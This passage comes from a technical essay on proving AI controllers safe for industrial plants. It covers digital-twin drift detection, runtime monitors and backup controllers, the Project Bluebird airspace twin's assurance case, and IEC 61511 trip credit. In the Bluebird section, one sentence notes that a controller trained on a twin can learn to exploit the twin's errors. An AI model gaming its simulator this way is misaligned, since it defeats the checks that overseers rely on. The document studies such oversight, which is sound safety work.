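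In May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, said the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Cybersecurity comes first, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects in that field. Industrial process control, water treatment and robots that work around people remain on her list of possible uses. She still describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour engineers could certify. But the programme ends in late 2027, and she leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

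HASH, a start-up in the programme, said in May 2026 that it was running pilots with chemical and biopharmaceutical companies and looking for partners in other industries.

ARIA cancelled the larger application phase before anyone could find out whether a twin would prove too inaccurate or a controller would fail verification, and neither problem was among its reasons. However, the point about slow feedback does apply to industrial plants. Recording enough runs of a single tank for a strong guarantee can take years, while a software team can run as many tests much faster.

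The cybersecurity work could still help with safety claims about plants. A proof about the cooled tank assumes that only the approved controller can move the valve. If an attacker can send commands over the internet, that assumption is false, however accurate the twin is. A verified firewall would make the assumption easier to justify.

### Guarantees about commands and guarantees about plants

In the cooling and distillation cases, the firmest safeguards were limits on commands. Software can check a command against a fixed limit before sending it, without a model of the plant. But nobody proved anything about how the plant responds to commands, which determines whether the water stays cold enough or the column's level stays steady. Limits on commands can't replace such a proof, because a series of permitted commands can still lead to an unsafe state.

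If an AI controller fails on a chiller or a column that people already know how to run, staff can reasonably fall back on the existing controls, which worked before. But ENEOS chose a task that conventional automatic control couldn't do, so the alternative to the AI controller is a person adjusting the valves. Operators who have rarely done this for four years may be slower or make more mistakes, and their skill would matter most when something unusual was happening.

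Formal proof has already been useful for the software of real machines. Ammann cites a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on machines that included a helicopter that can carry a crew. Such a proof can rely on a precise model of the processor, but to prove a controller safe for a distillation column, someone would first have to measure how wrong the simulator can be.

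## Detecting drift and renewing the proof

A measurement of a simulator's maximum error goes out of date as the plant changes. Rechecking the proof won't reveal this, because its mathematics stays correct even when the cooling coil changes. Somebody therefore has to keep comparing the running plant with the model and decide what to do when the two no longer match.

### What changes in a plant

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, lists ageing equipment, variable materials, degrading sensors and new operating regimes among the causes of drift. The table applies such causes to the cooled tank but gives no rates, because fouling and ageing depend on the plant's water, feedstock and temperature. Engineers have to get the rates from the plant's cleaning and replacement records.

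| Source of drift | How it usually arrives | What it changes for the tank | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Slowly, until someone cleans the coil | The valve's effect falls below 0.5 | Heat carried away by the cooling water |
| Wear | Slowly, sometimes ending in a jam | The valve opens late or only partly | A position sensor on the valve |
| Catalyst ageing | Slowly | The reaction gives off less heat | Composition of the product |
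| Sensor bias | Slowly, or at once after a replacement | The controller gets the wrong x | A second thermometer |
| Replaced part | At once | The valve's effect or its delay | Maintenance records |
| Software change | At once | The controller's commands or a pump's settings | Version numbers and a read-out of the settings |
| New feedstock | At once | The range of w, or the heat of reaction | Delivery papers and laboratory samples |
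| Undocumented modification | At once | Anything, such as a bypass around the cooler | Residuals or an inspection |

Replaced parts, software changes and new feedstock normally leave a record, so the operator can require a check of the model before the plant restarts. This is much easier in a closed facility, where one company keeps all the records. Fouling, sensor bias and bypasses that contractors fit without reporting them leave no record, so engineers need measurements to find them.

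Some changes don't affect a proof. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) distinguish a change in a model's inputs from concept drift, a change in how the output depends on those inputs. If hot weather makes the tank run warm more often, only the inputs have changed, and a proof that covers every temperature in the band still holds. But if the coil fouls, the same command removes less heat, and the proof no longer describes the tank.

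### A drift that a threshold misses

The simplest test raises an alarm when a residual, the measurement minus the twin's prediction, passes a fixed limit. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) applies this test to five measured quantities. The researchers set the limits by hand, partly from the precision of the sensors and partly from simulations of how a change in each component would affect the measurements. They treat the components' parameters as known while the measured and simulated values match.

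The tank example shows how that inference can fail. Suppose fouling halves the valve's effect from 0.5 to 0.25. In normal operation the tank stays within 0.5 °C of its set temperature, and the AI controller's command u is at most half the deviation, or 0.25. The lost cooling is at most 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06 °C a minute. The twin allows disturbances of up to 0.6 °C, so a threshold at 0.6 will almost never detect the change.

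The original proof showed that the tank stays within 2.4 °C of its set temperature. It relied on the controller sending at least 0.3x for a deviation of x, which with a clean coil leaves at most 0.75x after one minute. With the fouled coil, up to 0.825x remains, and the largest deviation rises to 0.6/0.175, or 3.4 °C. A new supplier's warmer feedstock could raise the largest disturbance from 0.6 to 0.9 °C. The table shows the proved limit on overheating in each case.

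| | Disturbance up to 0.6 °C | Disturbance up to 0.9 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean coil (valve effect 0.5) | 2.4 °C | 3.6 °C |
| Fouled coil (valve effect 0.25) | 3.4 °C | 5.1 °C |

The tank can tolerate either change but not both, because its limit is 5 °C. A tank that starts at 2 °C would pass that limit after 17 minutes of the largest disturbance. An engineer who assumed a clean coil could reasonably approve the new feedstock, but the approval would be wrong because this tank's coil is no longer clean.

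### Adding up small residuals

A shift of 0.06 °C is too small to detect in one minute but can be detected over an hour. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals so that a small persistent shift builds up while random errors mostly cancel. Each minute, the software subtracts 0.03 °C, half the shift the engineers want to find, from the residual and adds the result to a running total. The software resets the total to zero if it becomes negative and raises an alarm if it passes a chosen limit.

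Suppose the feed is slightly warm and the twin allows for this, so that with a clean coil the residuals average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Under a controller that sends u = 0.5x, the clean tank settles about 0.3 °C above its set temperature. After the fouling it settles at 0.5 °C, and the residuals average 0.06. Before the change the total loses 0.03 a minute on average and keeps returning to zero. Afterwards it gains 0.03 a minute. A standard approximation gives these averages:

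| Alarm limit for the total | Time between false alarms | Delay before a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 °C | 3 days | 32 minutes |
| 1.5 °C | 2 months | 48 minutes |
| 2.0 °C | 3½ years | 65 minutes |

Doubling the limit doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 400 times rarer. The highest of these limits is best for slow fouling, where a half-hour delay hardly matters. A jammed valve must be detected faster, so it makes sense to run a plain threshold test alongside the CUSUM. The approximation also assumes independent residuals, but a warm delivery raises several in a row, so a real tank would have more false alarms than the table shows.

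*OpenTwin* (2026), which describes a twin of a mobile-phone network, limits false alarms differently, using a statistic that on average never exceeds 1 while nothing has changed. If the alarm is set at 100, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however often the software checks. With an ordinary statistic, false alarms keep accumulating if the software checks a fixed threshold after every measurement. However, the *OpenTwin* alarm can be slower if drift begins after a long quiet period, because the statistic may have fallen far below 1 by then.

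None of these tests identifies the cause. If the feed becomes 0.06 °C a minute warmer, the CUSUM raises the same alarm as for a fouled coil. Chen and colleagues add that tests based on prediction errors can detect gradual drift late, because the errors may not grow at first. They instead monitor the gradient of the prediction loss, which measures how the error would change with a small change to each parameter.

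The gradient of the squared residual with respect to the tank's valve effect is twice the residual times the command, so residuals that grow with the command are useful evidence that this effect has changed. Fouling shifts the residuals only when the valve is open, whereas a warmer feed also shifts them when it is shut. But because the valve responds to the temperature, engineers may again need small test signals to tell weaker cooling from slower heat loss.

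### A faulty sensor or a changed plant

Residuals are poor at revealing a biased thermometer. Suppose the tank's thermometer slowly drifts until it reads 1 °C too low. The twin predicts the next reading from the current one, and both readings contain the same error, so nine tenths of it cancels and the residual shifts by only 0.1 °C. But the controller cools too little, and the upper temperature limit that the proof can guarantee rises from 2.4 to 3.0 °C above the set temperature.

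A second thermometer reveals the problem much sooner. If each has independent random errors of about 0.1 °C, the average difference between them over an hour has a standard error of about 0.02 °C, so a bias of 0.1 °C in one of them stands out within an hour. A real temperature change in the tank shifts both readings equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

When two thermometers disagree, a third can usually show which is wrong, because the one that differs from the other two has probably drifted. If all three agree with each other but not with the twin, the plant or its feed has probably changed. This reasoning fails if all three share a fault, for example because a technician calibrated them against the same bad reference or because they all sit in the same cool corner of the tank.

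The heat balance on the cooling water protects against shared faults. Even if all the tank's thermometers were wrong, it would show about 17 kilowatts per unit of command after the fouling, instead of 35.

### Continuous validation of a small crane

Engineers normally validate a model before they use it. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) applies the same methods while the system is running. The system is a laboratory-scale harbour crane, about 50 by 70 centimetres, which lifts a small container, moves it sideways and sets it down. The twin simulates each move, and software compares the simulation with the measured position, speed and swing.

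They used five measures of error, including the root-mean-square error and the average relative error, and set the alarm threshold for each at its highest value in ten normal moves. They wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would slow the crane's cart, but couldn't tighten its screws by the same amount each time. So they left the crane unchanged and raised the maximum speed in the model by 2 to 20 per cent, with ten moves at each setting.

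The root-mean-square error detected the mismatch from 5 per cent upwards using the speed data, from 10 per cent using the position data and from 15 per cent using the swing data. The average relative error detected it from 2 per cent using the position data but failed with the swing data. The total normalised Euclidean distance stayed around or below its threshold even for large mismatches. All five measures had worked in an earlier simulation in which the rope had the wrong length, so success with one simulated fault did not reliably predict success with real measurements of another.

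The thresholds would cause too many false alarms in a busy port. If normal moves are interchangeable, the next one has a one in eleven chance of exceeding the highest value of the previous ten. A crane that makes 20 moves an hour would therefore average almost two false alarms an hour from each measure. Reducing the rate to one false alarm per thousand moves would require setting the threshold from 999 normal moves. The crane would complete these in about 50 hours, but a tank with one-hour runs would need six weeks. Mertens and Denil accept that there is no ready-made way to choose a threshold.

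The tank's operation also has no natural beginning or end. For such processes, the paper suggests cutting the record into windows, such as the last five minutes. It assumes that nobody can experiment on a working system, so its checks cover only conditions that occur in normal operation.

When a check fails, engineers estimate the changed parameter again. Across the 50 mismatched moves, the crane's real top speed averaged 0.282 metres per second. When the search started from the planned speed, the estimates averaged 0.294, about 4 per cent too high. Their standard deviation was 0.024, so an estimate from a single move could easily be 8 per cent out. When the search started 10 per cent lower, the estimates averaged 0.279. If no parameter value makes the model fit, the system's structure has changed and engineers need new equations. Mertens and Denil's method does not cover that harder problem.

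### Why an updated twin needs a new proof

A twin could make such corrections automatically, for example with the Kalman filter that follows the valve's effect as the coil gets dirty. This keeps the forecasts accurate but doesn't ensure that the controller stays safe. Once the twin's valve effect has changed from 0.5 to 0.25, the old proof applies to an equation that the twin no longer uses. A new proof succeeds if disturbances stay below 0.6 °C and fails if they reach 0.9 °C. In the second case, this controller can't be proved to keep the tank safe, even though the twin may describe the tank perfectly.

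Updating the twin can also hide the drift. If updates keep the twin's valve effect matched to the real one as it falls by 1 per cent a week, the residuals stay near zero for the 69 weeks the effect takes to halve, so no residual test on the updated twin would raise an alarm. The same happens with the biased thermometer, because an update can lower the twin's feed temperature slightly to account for the 0.1 °C shift, and the twin's predictions then match the wrong readings.

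Chen and colleagues warn that a neural-network twin updated with a small amount of recent data may lose what it had learned about other conditions. Their method changes only a small set of added weights, then tests the updated network before using it. The test compares the old and new networks' errors on the same stretch of data, and resamples whole blocks of neighbouring measurements because these are not independent. In a simulated metal-printing process whose material gradually changed, the method improved control and reduced violations of the process limits.

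That is a sensible test of whether an update improves the forecasts, but it isn't enough for a safety proof. Recent data from the tank contain no strong cooling, so an update could improve every forecast in ordinary running while making the predictions at u = 10 worse. A verifier also has to check the new model together with a new bound on its error.

It is therefore better to keep two copies of the twin: a frozen copy with the parameters and error range used in the proof, and a live copy that follows the plant. Engineers can use the live copy to schedule cleaning and see how far each parameter has moved, while the residual tests compare the plant with the frozen copy. They update the frozen copy only after a new proof. The National Academies committee wants users to be clearly informed of every update and any resulting change in the validation results. For a proved controller, users should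 also be told whether the proof still holds.

### Proving a range in advance

Drift is easiest to handle when the proof already covers it. If the verifier treats the valve's effect as unknown between 0.25 and 0.5, with disturbances up to 0.6 °C, it proves a limit of 3.4 °C. The coil can then lose half its effect without requiring a new proof. The guaranteed band is wider even while the coil is clean, but this is no drawback if safety is the only concern.

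With disturbances up to 0.9 °C, the range has to be narrower. The proof works for any valve effect down to about 0.27, so engineers could prove a range from 0.3 to 0.5, which gives a limit of 4.7 °C. They would then clean the coil before the live estimate reaches 0.3. If the valve effect falls by 1 per cent a week, that allows almost a year between cleanings. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.05, they have to clean the coil at 0.35.

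This method works for any change that engineers can express as a parameter with a known range. Lützow and colleagues also suggest it for their brake, where one analysis could cover every permitted piston area and hydraulic delay. The method doesn't help with a bypass pipe that nobody anticipated, because no parameter in the model represents it.

### Widening the error range at once

After an unexpected change, engineers can keep the equation and widen its range of errors. Lützow and colleagues give three versions of this for their reachset-conformant models. If the plant hasn't changed, the new range must contain the whole old range and any new data. If the plant has changed, the new range need only contain a shrunken copy of the old one, and engineers choose the shrinking factor based on how much they still trust the old data. A factor of zero discards the old data.

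If they have no data from after the change, they add a margin based on engineering judgement and repeat the reachability analysis. This is quick and usually conservative, but Lützow and colleagues say it gives no statistical guarantee until there are enough new measurements.

They tried the version for a changed plant on the brake with the doubled controller setting. With only one test from the modified brake, they kept a factor of 0.99. The update widened the allowances from 1.30 to 1.71 for the pressure response and from 0.27 to 0.73 for the torque reading. The new reachable sets contained the whole test, but the fitting procedure required this, so the result shows that the update can be carried out, not that the new sets would contain the next test.

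Widening the range can also make the proved limit looser than necessary. To cover the tank's fouling this way, the range for w has to grow from 0.6 to 1.2 °C, because the verifier must combine the smallest command with the cooling lost at the largest one. The proved limit is then 4.8 °C, instead of 3.4 °C when the valve is modelled as the cause. With the warmer feedstock as well, the proof fails by a wide margin. A wider range is therefore most useful in the first hours after a change, before anyone has found the cause.

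Recalibrating the model afterwards takes 29 days of new data from the tank, even if the operator accepts that 1 per cent of one-hour runs may fall outside the model. If the coil keeps fouling by 1 per cent a week, its effect falls by another 4 per cent in that time, and the later runs no longer come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. It makes more sense to clean the coil first and recalibrate while the plant is stable.

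### Checking the model while the plant runs

Software can also check at every step whether the plant still behaves as the proof assumed. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive such checks from the verified model and prove them correct.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains how this carries a proof over to a real machine. Most of the proof is finished in advance and covers every path the model allows. While the machine runs, a monitor compares each pair of successive measurements with the model. If the model allows every step so far, the proof covers the machine's whole path up to that point. Another check compares the controller's commands with those the proof permits, and a veto triggers a safe fallback. Like a Simplex monitor, ModelPlex checks the commands, but it also checks the plant.

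For the tank, the check on commands requires u to lie between 0.3x and 0.5x, so it would also catch a retrained network that behaves differently. The check on the plant requires the residual to be at most 0.6 °C. As long as both checks pass, the lost cooling and the real disturbance together stay within the range that the proof allows, so the tank stays within 2.4 °C even if nobody knows the valve's real effect.

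Suppose the coil has fouled unnoticed, the tank is at 0.5 °C, and a warm delivery adds 0.9 °C a minute. The first residual is about 0.96, so the monitor raises an alarm at once, while the tank would take 19 minutes under these conditions to pass 5 °C. The threshold was useless for detecting the fouling alone, but it is good enough here because it detects the combined effect of the fouling and the delivery as soon as that effect exceeds what the proof allows.

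The monitor also changes what the coverage figures mean. If 1 per cent of one-hour runs leave the model, an unmonitored plant would spend about 88 hours a year outside its proof without anyone knowing. With the monitor, the plant has between one and two alarms a week, each followed by a switch to the backup, which may be a nuisance but is much safer.

Sensor error weakens the monitor's guarantee. If the thermometer has errors of up to 0.2 °C, two successive errors can hide up to 0.38 °C of a residual. When an alarm set at 0.6 °C does not go off, the true residual is therefore only guaranteed to be below 0.98 °C. The verifier has to prove the controller safe for that larger range, which gives a limit of about 4.0 °C. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can measure only partly. The monitor would still miss a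 slow bias larger than the assumed error, so the tank still needs its second and third thermometers.

A model can also be wrong in a harmless way. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball, with a proof that it never rises above the height it was dropped from. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses some, so it triggers the monitor on its first bounce, even though it stays below its starting height. A proof that covered a range of speed losses would avoid this false alarm. Similarly, a proof that covered a range for the valve's effect would spare the tank's operators many alarms about normal fouling.

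The monitor's software could contain mistakes too. The tool VeriPhy turns the checks into machine code through a chain of proofs, partly because the mathematical conditions use exact real numbers, which a processor can't use.

### Running the plant until a new proof exists

After an alarm, the backup controller takes over immediately. Its proof should assume less than the main controller's, since the alarm means something is already outside the main model. The tank's backup sends u = 0.4x. With the fouled coil and disturbances of 0.9 °C, it keeps the tank within 4.5 °C, so it can handle the combination for which the AI controller's proof fails. With the same disturbances, it works for any valve effect down to 0.2.

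Naeem, Seceleanu and Seceleanu take the opposite approach in *Contract-Based Runtime Monitoring for a Smart House Digital Twin*, using a small prototype with a temperature sensor, a fan, a warning light and a buzzer. When the physical controller breaks a rule, a neural network in the twin that imitates the controller takes over. When the sensor reading is missing or implausible, the twin's predicted temperature replaces it. The prototype kept running when the researchers removed parts of the sensor signal, and it switched to the twin within one sampling cycle.

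This arrangement would be a poor one for a chemical plant, because the twin predicts the temperature from the last three values without accounting for whether the fan is on. If the sensor sends no new readings, those values soon become the twin's own predictions, and the error can grow uncorrected. Naeem and colleagues present the system as work in progress and suggest filtering the twin's output in safety-critical uses. A plant would do better to fall back on a separate sensor and a simple controller already proved safe.

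While the backup is running, the operator has time to find the cause and can often restore the old conditions faster than anyone can prove the controller safe under new ones. For the tank, either cleaning the coil or refusing the warm deliveries is enough, because the proof fails only when both problems are present. Slowing the feed may also reduce the disturbance, but a slower feed carries away less heat, which changes the coefficient of 0.9, so the verifier has to check the new value.

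If the change is permanent, for example because the old feedstock is no longer available, the controller needs a new proof or a new limit on its commands. Software could raise any cooling command below 0.4x to 0.4x before sending it to the valve, which would give the AI controller the same 4.5 °C limit as the backup. Verifying this limit takes minutes, whereas a retrained network has to be verified again from the beginning.

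The AI controller should regain control of the valve only when the proof's conditions hold again and a person has confirmed that they do. An hour of small residuals under the backup isn't sufficient evidence, because the residuals were also small throughout the weeks when the coil was fouling. The cooling-water measurement is a better test, since it shows the valve's effect directly.

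## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

Before an AI controller takes over the tank's valve, somebody other than its developers should decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. This assessor may work for a regulator, an insurer or the plant's owner, and will receive a twin, an error range, a proof and a plan for detecting drift. The tank can still be unsafe even if each of these is sound, for example if the plant runs a newer version of the network than the one the proof covers.

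### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a document that explains why a system is fit for use. It splits one broad claim into smaller claims until a test result, proof or inspection record can support each one directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims together support the broad one. According to *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), safety-critical industries favour this form because it is simple and easy to trace. Many companies draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for assumptions and justifications. Some researchers now use language models to draft the arguments, which makes it more important to check that the supporting evidence exists.

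A proof supports only part of such a case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives an example in which the claim that a system always reaches a safe state after an alarm is split into three smaller claims. A model checker's result supports one of them, and expert opinion supports the other two. The tank's proof also leaves open whether the equation describes the tank and whether staying within 5 °C prevents a toxic release. The mathematics is probably the part least likely to be wrong, so it should not take up most of an assessor's time.

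### The case for a twin of UK airspace

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has published much of the assurance case for a digital twin of the airspace that NATS controls from its London Area Control Centre, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. Developers use the twin to train and test AI agents that tell aircraft when to climb, descend or turn. It can replay recorded flights, or predict new ones with energy equations and corrections learned from past radar data. Aircraft of the same type fly differently, so the twin can also generate many possible paths for one flight.

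Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out the case. Their broad claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They support it with eleven smaller claims in four groups, and each group depends on the one before:

- the data that enters the twin matches the real world;
- the twin represents and replays that data correctly;
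- its predicted flights match the replayed ones;
- AI agents can exchange data with the twin, and people can assess the agents' performance and plans.

This order helps to locate errors. If a replayed aircraft is already in the wrong place, the fault lies in the data or the replay, so the prediction model doesn't need adjusting. Keane and colleagues' case lists the evidence they need and any thresholds they have set for it. They don't yet claim that the twin has passed.

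Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, report some of the results:

| Test | Result | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for descending Boeing 737-800s over one week | 17 knots in airspeed, 566 feet per minute in rate of descent | Beat the industry's usual model, which was out by 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute |
| Distribution of times to reach the bottom of a descent | Cumulative shares of real and simulated flights differ by up to 16 percentage points | No fixed threshold |
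| Replication of 31 exercises from the controllers' training course | Average errors well below the threshold in every exercise | 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically |

The three standards differ in quality. Beating an older model shows progress, but the older model may have been poor. An error of 566 feet per minute that lasted a minute would use up more than half of the 1,000 feet that normally separates aircraft vertically. The test week, in July 2019, falls within the three months that supplied the training data, so the result is little evidence of how the twin would perform in winter or with today's traffic. The second test has no threshold, so the twin can't fail it. Keane and colleagues explain that a suitable threshold would depend on the aircraft type and the number of samples, and for now they look for visual similarity and for improvement on their own earlier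 models.

The third standard is the best because training-college instructors chose it after judging that smaller errors would hardly affect which aircraft come into conflict. But the published results are averages over all the aircraft in an exercise, and an average can be small even when one aircraft is far out of place. The assurance case also requires the largest error on each flight path, which is a better test.

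This evidence seems reasonable for a training environment, where a wrong prediction endangers nobody and qualified controllers assess the agents separately. It would be too weak for live traffic. Keane and colleagues say that operational use would need stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of rare large errors instead of averages.

Both papers assess the twin by itself and leave the operational safety of the AI agents for later. Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether to assure a twin and an agent separately or together, since the combination may behave in ways that neither does alone. Assuring them together seems safer, because a controller trained on a twin can learn to exploit the twin's errors. NATS also uses the twin's technology to recruit trainee controllers, a separate purpose that a case written for AI agents doesn't cover.

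Keane and colleagues note that, according to European and US aviation regulators, current certification can't accommodate a model that keeps learning while in use. A tank twin that updates itself from live data has the same problem, because each update needs a new proof.

Airspace is also a much less closed system than a plant. Air traffic controllers usually don't know, and can't measure, an aircraft's mass, its performance settings or how quickly its pilot will respond. Aircraft arrive late from neighbouring sectors, storms divert them, and military activity or a failed radio can disrupt the plan. A chemical company can refuse a warm delivery or stop the feed, but a controller can't stop aircraft already in the air. The probabilistic twin suits these conditions because it represents the usual spread of behaviour. A worst-case proof would need limits on that behaviour, and there are few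 besides the aircraft's physical limits.

### What standards ask for

Companies can use a recommended practice from DNV (2023), a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, as a general checklist for a twin. It covers the twin's quality, deployment and maintenance, the risk of relying on its information, and the maturity of the organisations that build and run it. Organisational maturity can affect whether a model stays accurate. For example, western North America's grid models stayed wrong for years partly because the industry had lost the engineers who understood them.

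DNV's requirements depend on how critical the application is. Eriksson's *Quality Assurance of Digital Twins* describes a scale from twins that only describe equipment, through diagnosis and prediction, to full automation. A twin that schedules coil cleaning for the tank therefore needs less evidence than one that supports a proof, even if their equations are identical. DNV also has a separate practice, which GlobalSpec dates to September 2023, for systems that contain AI. A tank with a twin and a neural-network controller would come under both practices, which are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

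The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Companies will have legal duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for these systems. A controller that only optimises production, with separate equipment for safety, may fall outside that class, which gives companies a legal as well as a technical reason to keep production control and safety separate.

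For a chemical tank, the most important standard is probably IEC 61511, on the safety systems of process plants. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats it as accepted good practice in *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which helps its assessors judge safety reports from major-hazard sites. The standard was not written for digital twins, but it covers them as simulation and modelling tools, which a safety assessment may have to examine, depending on how much safety relies on them (IEC, 2003). The assessor looks at whether the tools' calibration is traceable, how they have performed in use, and which defects users have found. A company should be able to supply this information for the tank's twin.

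### How much credit a control system gets

A process plant has an ordinary control system that keeps it running from minute to minute. It also has a separate safety system, often called a trip, with its own sensors, logic and valves, which shuts the process down when a reading passes a limit. HSE's *Functional safety* explains that companies normally design control systems to maximise production, and that the failure of these systems can often lead to accidents.

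IEC therefore limits how much an operator can claim for an ordinary control system. The operator may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Any protective function in the control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. An operator who wants to claim more has to design the control system to the safety standard. These limits come from the 2003 edition, and the later wording keeps the tenfold limit, according to Kenexis, a consultancy whose president, Ed Marszal, has worked on a related US standards committee since 1994.

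Separate safety functions can earn much more, depending on their safety integrity level:

| Level | Failures when the function has to act | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures if it acts continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
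| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |

The IEC advises plants to avoid safety integrity level 4 where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain. Making the process safer or adding a layer of protection is usually better.

The share of time a trip is out of order depends heavily on how often it is tested. Suppose the tank's trip develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average. If technicians test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the trip is out of order about 1 per cent of the time. If they test it every five years, the figure is about 5 per cent.

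Suppose the AI controller fails dangerously once in 11 years, the most optimistic figure IEC allows. With a trip that fails 1 time in 100, the tank overheats about once in 1,100 years. The company could add the monitor described earlier, which checks each command before passing it on. If it runs in the ordinary control system, it can be credited with reducing the accident rate by at most a factor of ten, to about one in 11,000 years. A proof that the monitor's logic is perfect doesn't change this, because the limit also has to cover its hardware, its wiring and the people who maintain it.

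The layers also have to be independent. Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid in a tube, which can burst if the flow stops. The control system can turn the flame down and sound an alarm for the operator. The company may claim both protections if a pump has failed, but only one if the control system itself caused the low flow, and that one needs its own sensor and its own input and output circuits. A second controller on standby doesn't count as independent, because it takes over only if the system detects that the first has failed. On this reading, a company that runs the AI controller, the monitor and the twin's drift alarm on one ordinary control system can't claim both the monitor and the alarm against a failure of the controller.

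### Whether a trip makes the proof unnecessary

Many process engineers would say that a good trip makes a proof of the AI controller pointless. The trip compares a temperature with a limit, so it works the same way whether the controller is a person, a simple rule or a network that changes every night. It also responds to problems that a proof assumes away, such as a software bug or an intruder who sends false commands. Technicians can test the actual equipment, and its parts have failure records. The proof depends on a twin that needs months of data and goes out of date as the coil gets dirty. Plants have always assumed that their control systems will fail, and the distillation column in Japan relied on interlocks, not on a proof. If the AI controller gets no extra credit for being proved safe, the money for the proof would be better spent on another thermometer.

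This argument is strong when the process is slow and has an obvious safe state. But a trip has to act before the damage is done, and IEC requires designers to specify how quickly it must act. The tank's heater can add 5 °C in a minute. If a faulty network sends full heat when the tank is at its set temperature, and the feed adds another 0.6 °C, the tank will be 5.6 °C above the set temperature one minute later. A trip that reads the thermometer once a minute would act too late.

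The company can solve this by fitting a smaller heater. Changing the equipment is often better than proving something about the software. Suppose the new heater adds at most 1 °C a minute, the trip's thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 °C, and its emergency cooling takes three minutes to start. If the trip acts at 3.1 °C and cuts the heater, the tank reaches at most 4.96 °C, whatever the network does.

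However, that calculation uses the twin's equation and its 0.6 °C limit on disturbances. If a delivery adds 0.9 °C a minute, the tank can reach almost 6 °C before the emergency cooling starts. The same delivery violates the assumption behind the controller's proof, so both protections would fail together. An assessor could easily overlook this because the drawings would show separate thermometers and wires. The trip's set point should come from other evidence, such as a timed heating test and the greatest heat that the feed pipe can deliver.

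A second weakness of trips is that some processes have no simple safe state. If the trip only switches off the heater and shuts the cooling valve, a cold feed can take the tank from its set temperature to below −5 °C in 18 minutes, and the liquid solidifies. The trip would also have to stop the feed or start another heater. Trips that each work properly can also be dangerous in combination. IEC asks designers to list states that are safe individually but hazardous together, and gives overloaded emergency storage as an example. Suppose ten tanks drain into one emergency vessel that can hold the contents of two. Separate controllers would rarely fail at the same time, but one AI controller that runs all ten tanks can make the same mistake in each. A proof about all ten tanks could rule out overloading the vessel, provided that the specification includes the vessel.

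A proof covers only the hazards in its specification, just as a trip covers only the variable it measures. Proofs can therefore catch hazards that trips miss only if the specification includes them. The advantage of a proof is that it can cover sequences and combinations of conditions, such as the rapid temperature changes that could crack a glass lining.

A proof also helps keep the trip from acting too often. The calculation above used a failure rate of once in 11 years for the AI controller. If the controller fails every year, the tank with both the trip and the monitor overheats about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 11,000. It is hard to tell from experience which figure is right, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) takes about 34 years without a failure. Managers are also tempted to weaken trips that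 act often. Marszal describes companies that delay a furnace's trip because restarting takes so long.

The safety claim for a tank like this should therefore rest mainly on the trip, and the proof should support the assumption about how often the trip is needed. The proof matters more where the process can change faster than any practical trip can respond, or where shutting down is itself dangerous. Even in those cases, a proof is not a good reason to remove the trip, because the trip is there in case the twin is wrong.

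### An assessor's table for the tank

The table below assumes the smaller heater, a trip set at 3.1 °C, and thermometers accurate to within 0.2 °C. If the tank starts within 2 °C of its set temperature and the claims about the valve, disturbances, controller and thermometers hold, the tank stays within 2.9 °C of that temperature, so a working trip never has to act. The intervals are examples, and an operator should set their own from the plant's failure and cleaning records. IEC also requires procedures that define how often audits take place and how independent the auditors are. The people who trained the network shouldn't be the only ones who check it.

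| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it | Who checks, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within 5 °C prevents a toxic release and a blockage | Laboratory tests and the hazard analysis | The thermometers represent the whole tank | Gas or solids at a permitted temperature | Process chemist, yearly and before any new feedstock |
| Each unit of command cools the tank by 0.4 to 0.5 °C a minute | Heat balance on the cooling water | The valve behaves the same at every permitted opening | Less than 28 kilowatts removed per unit of command | Maintenance engineer, weekly |
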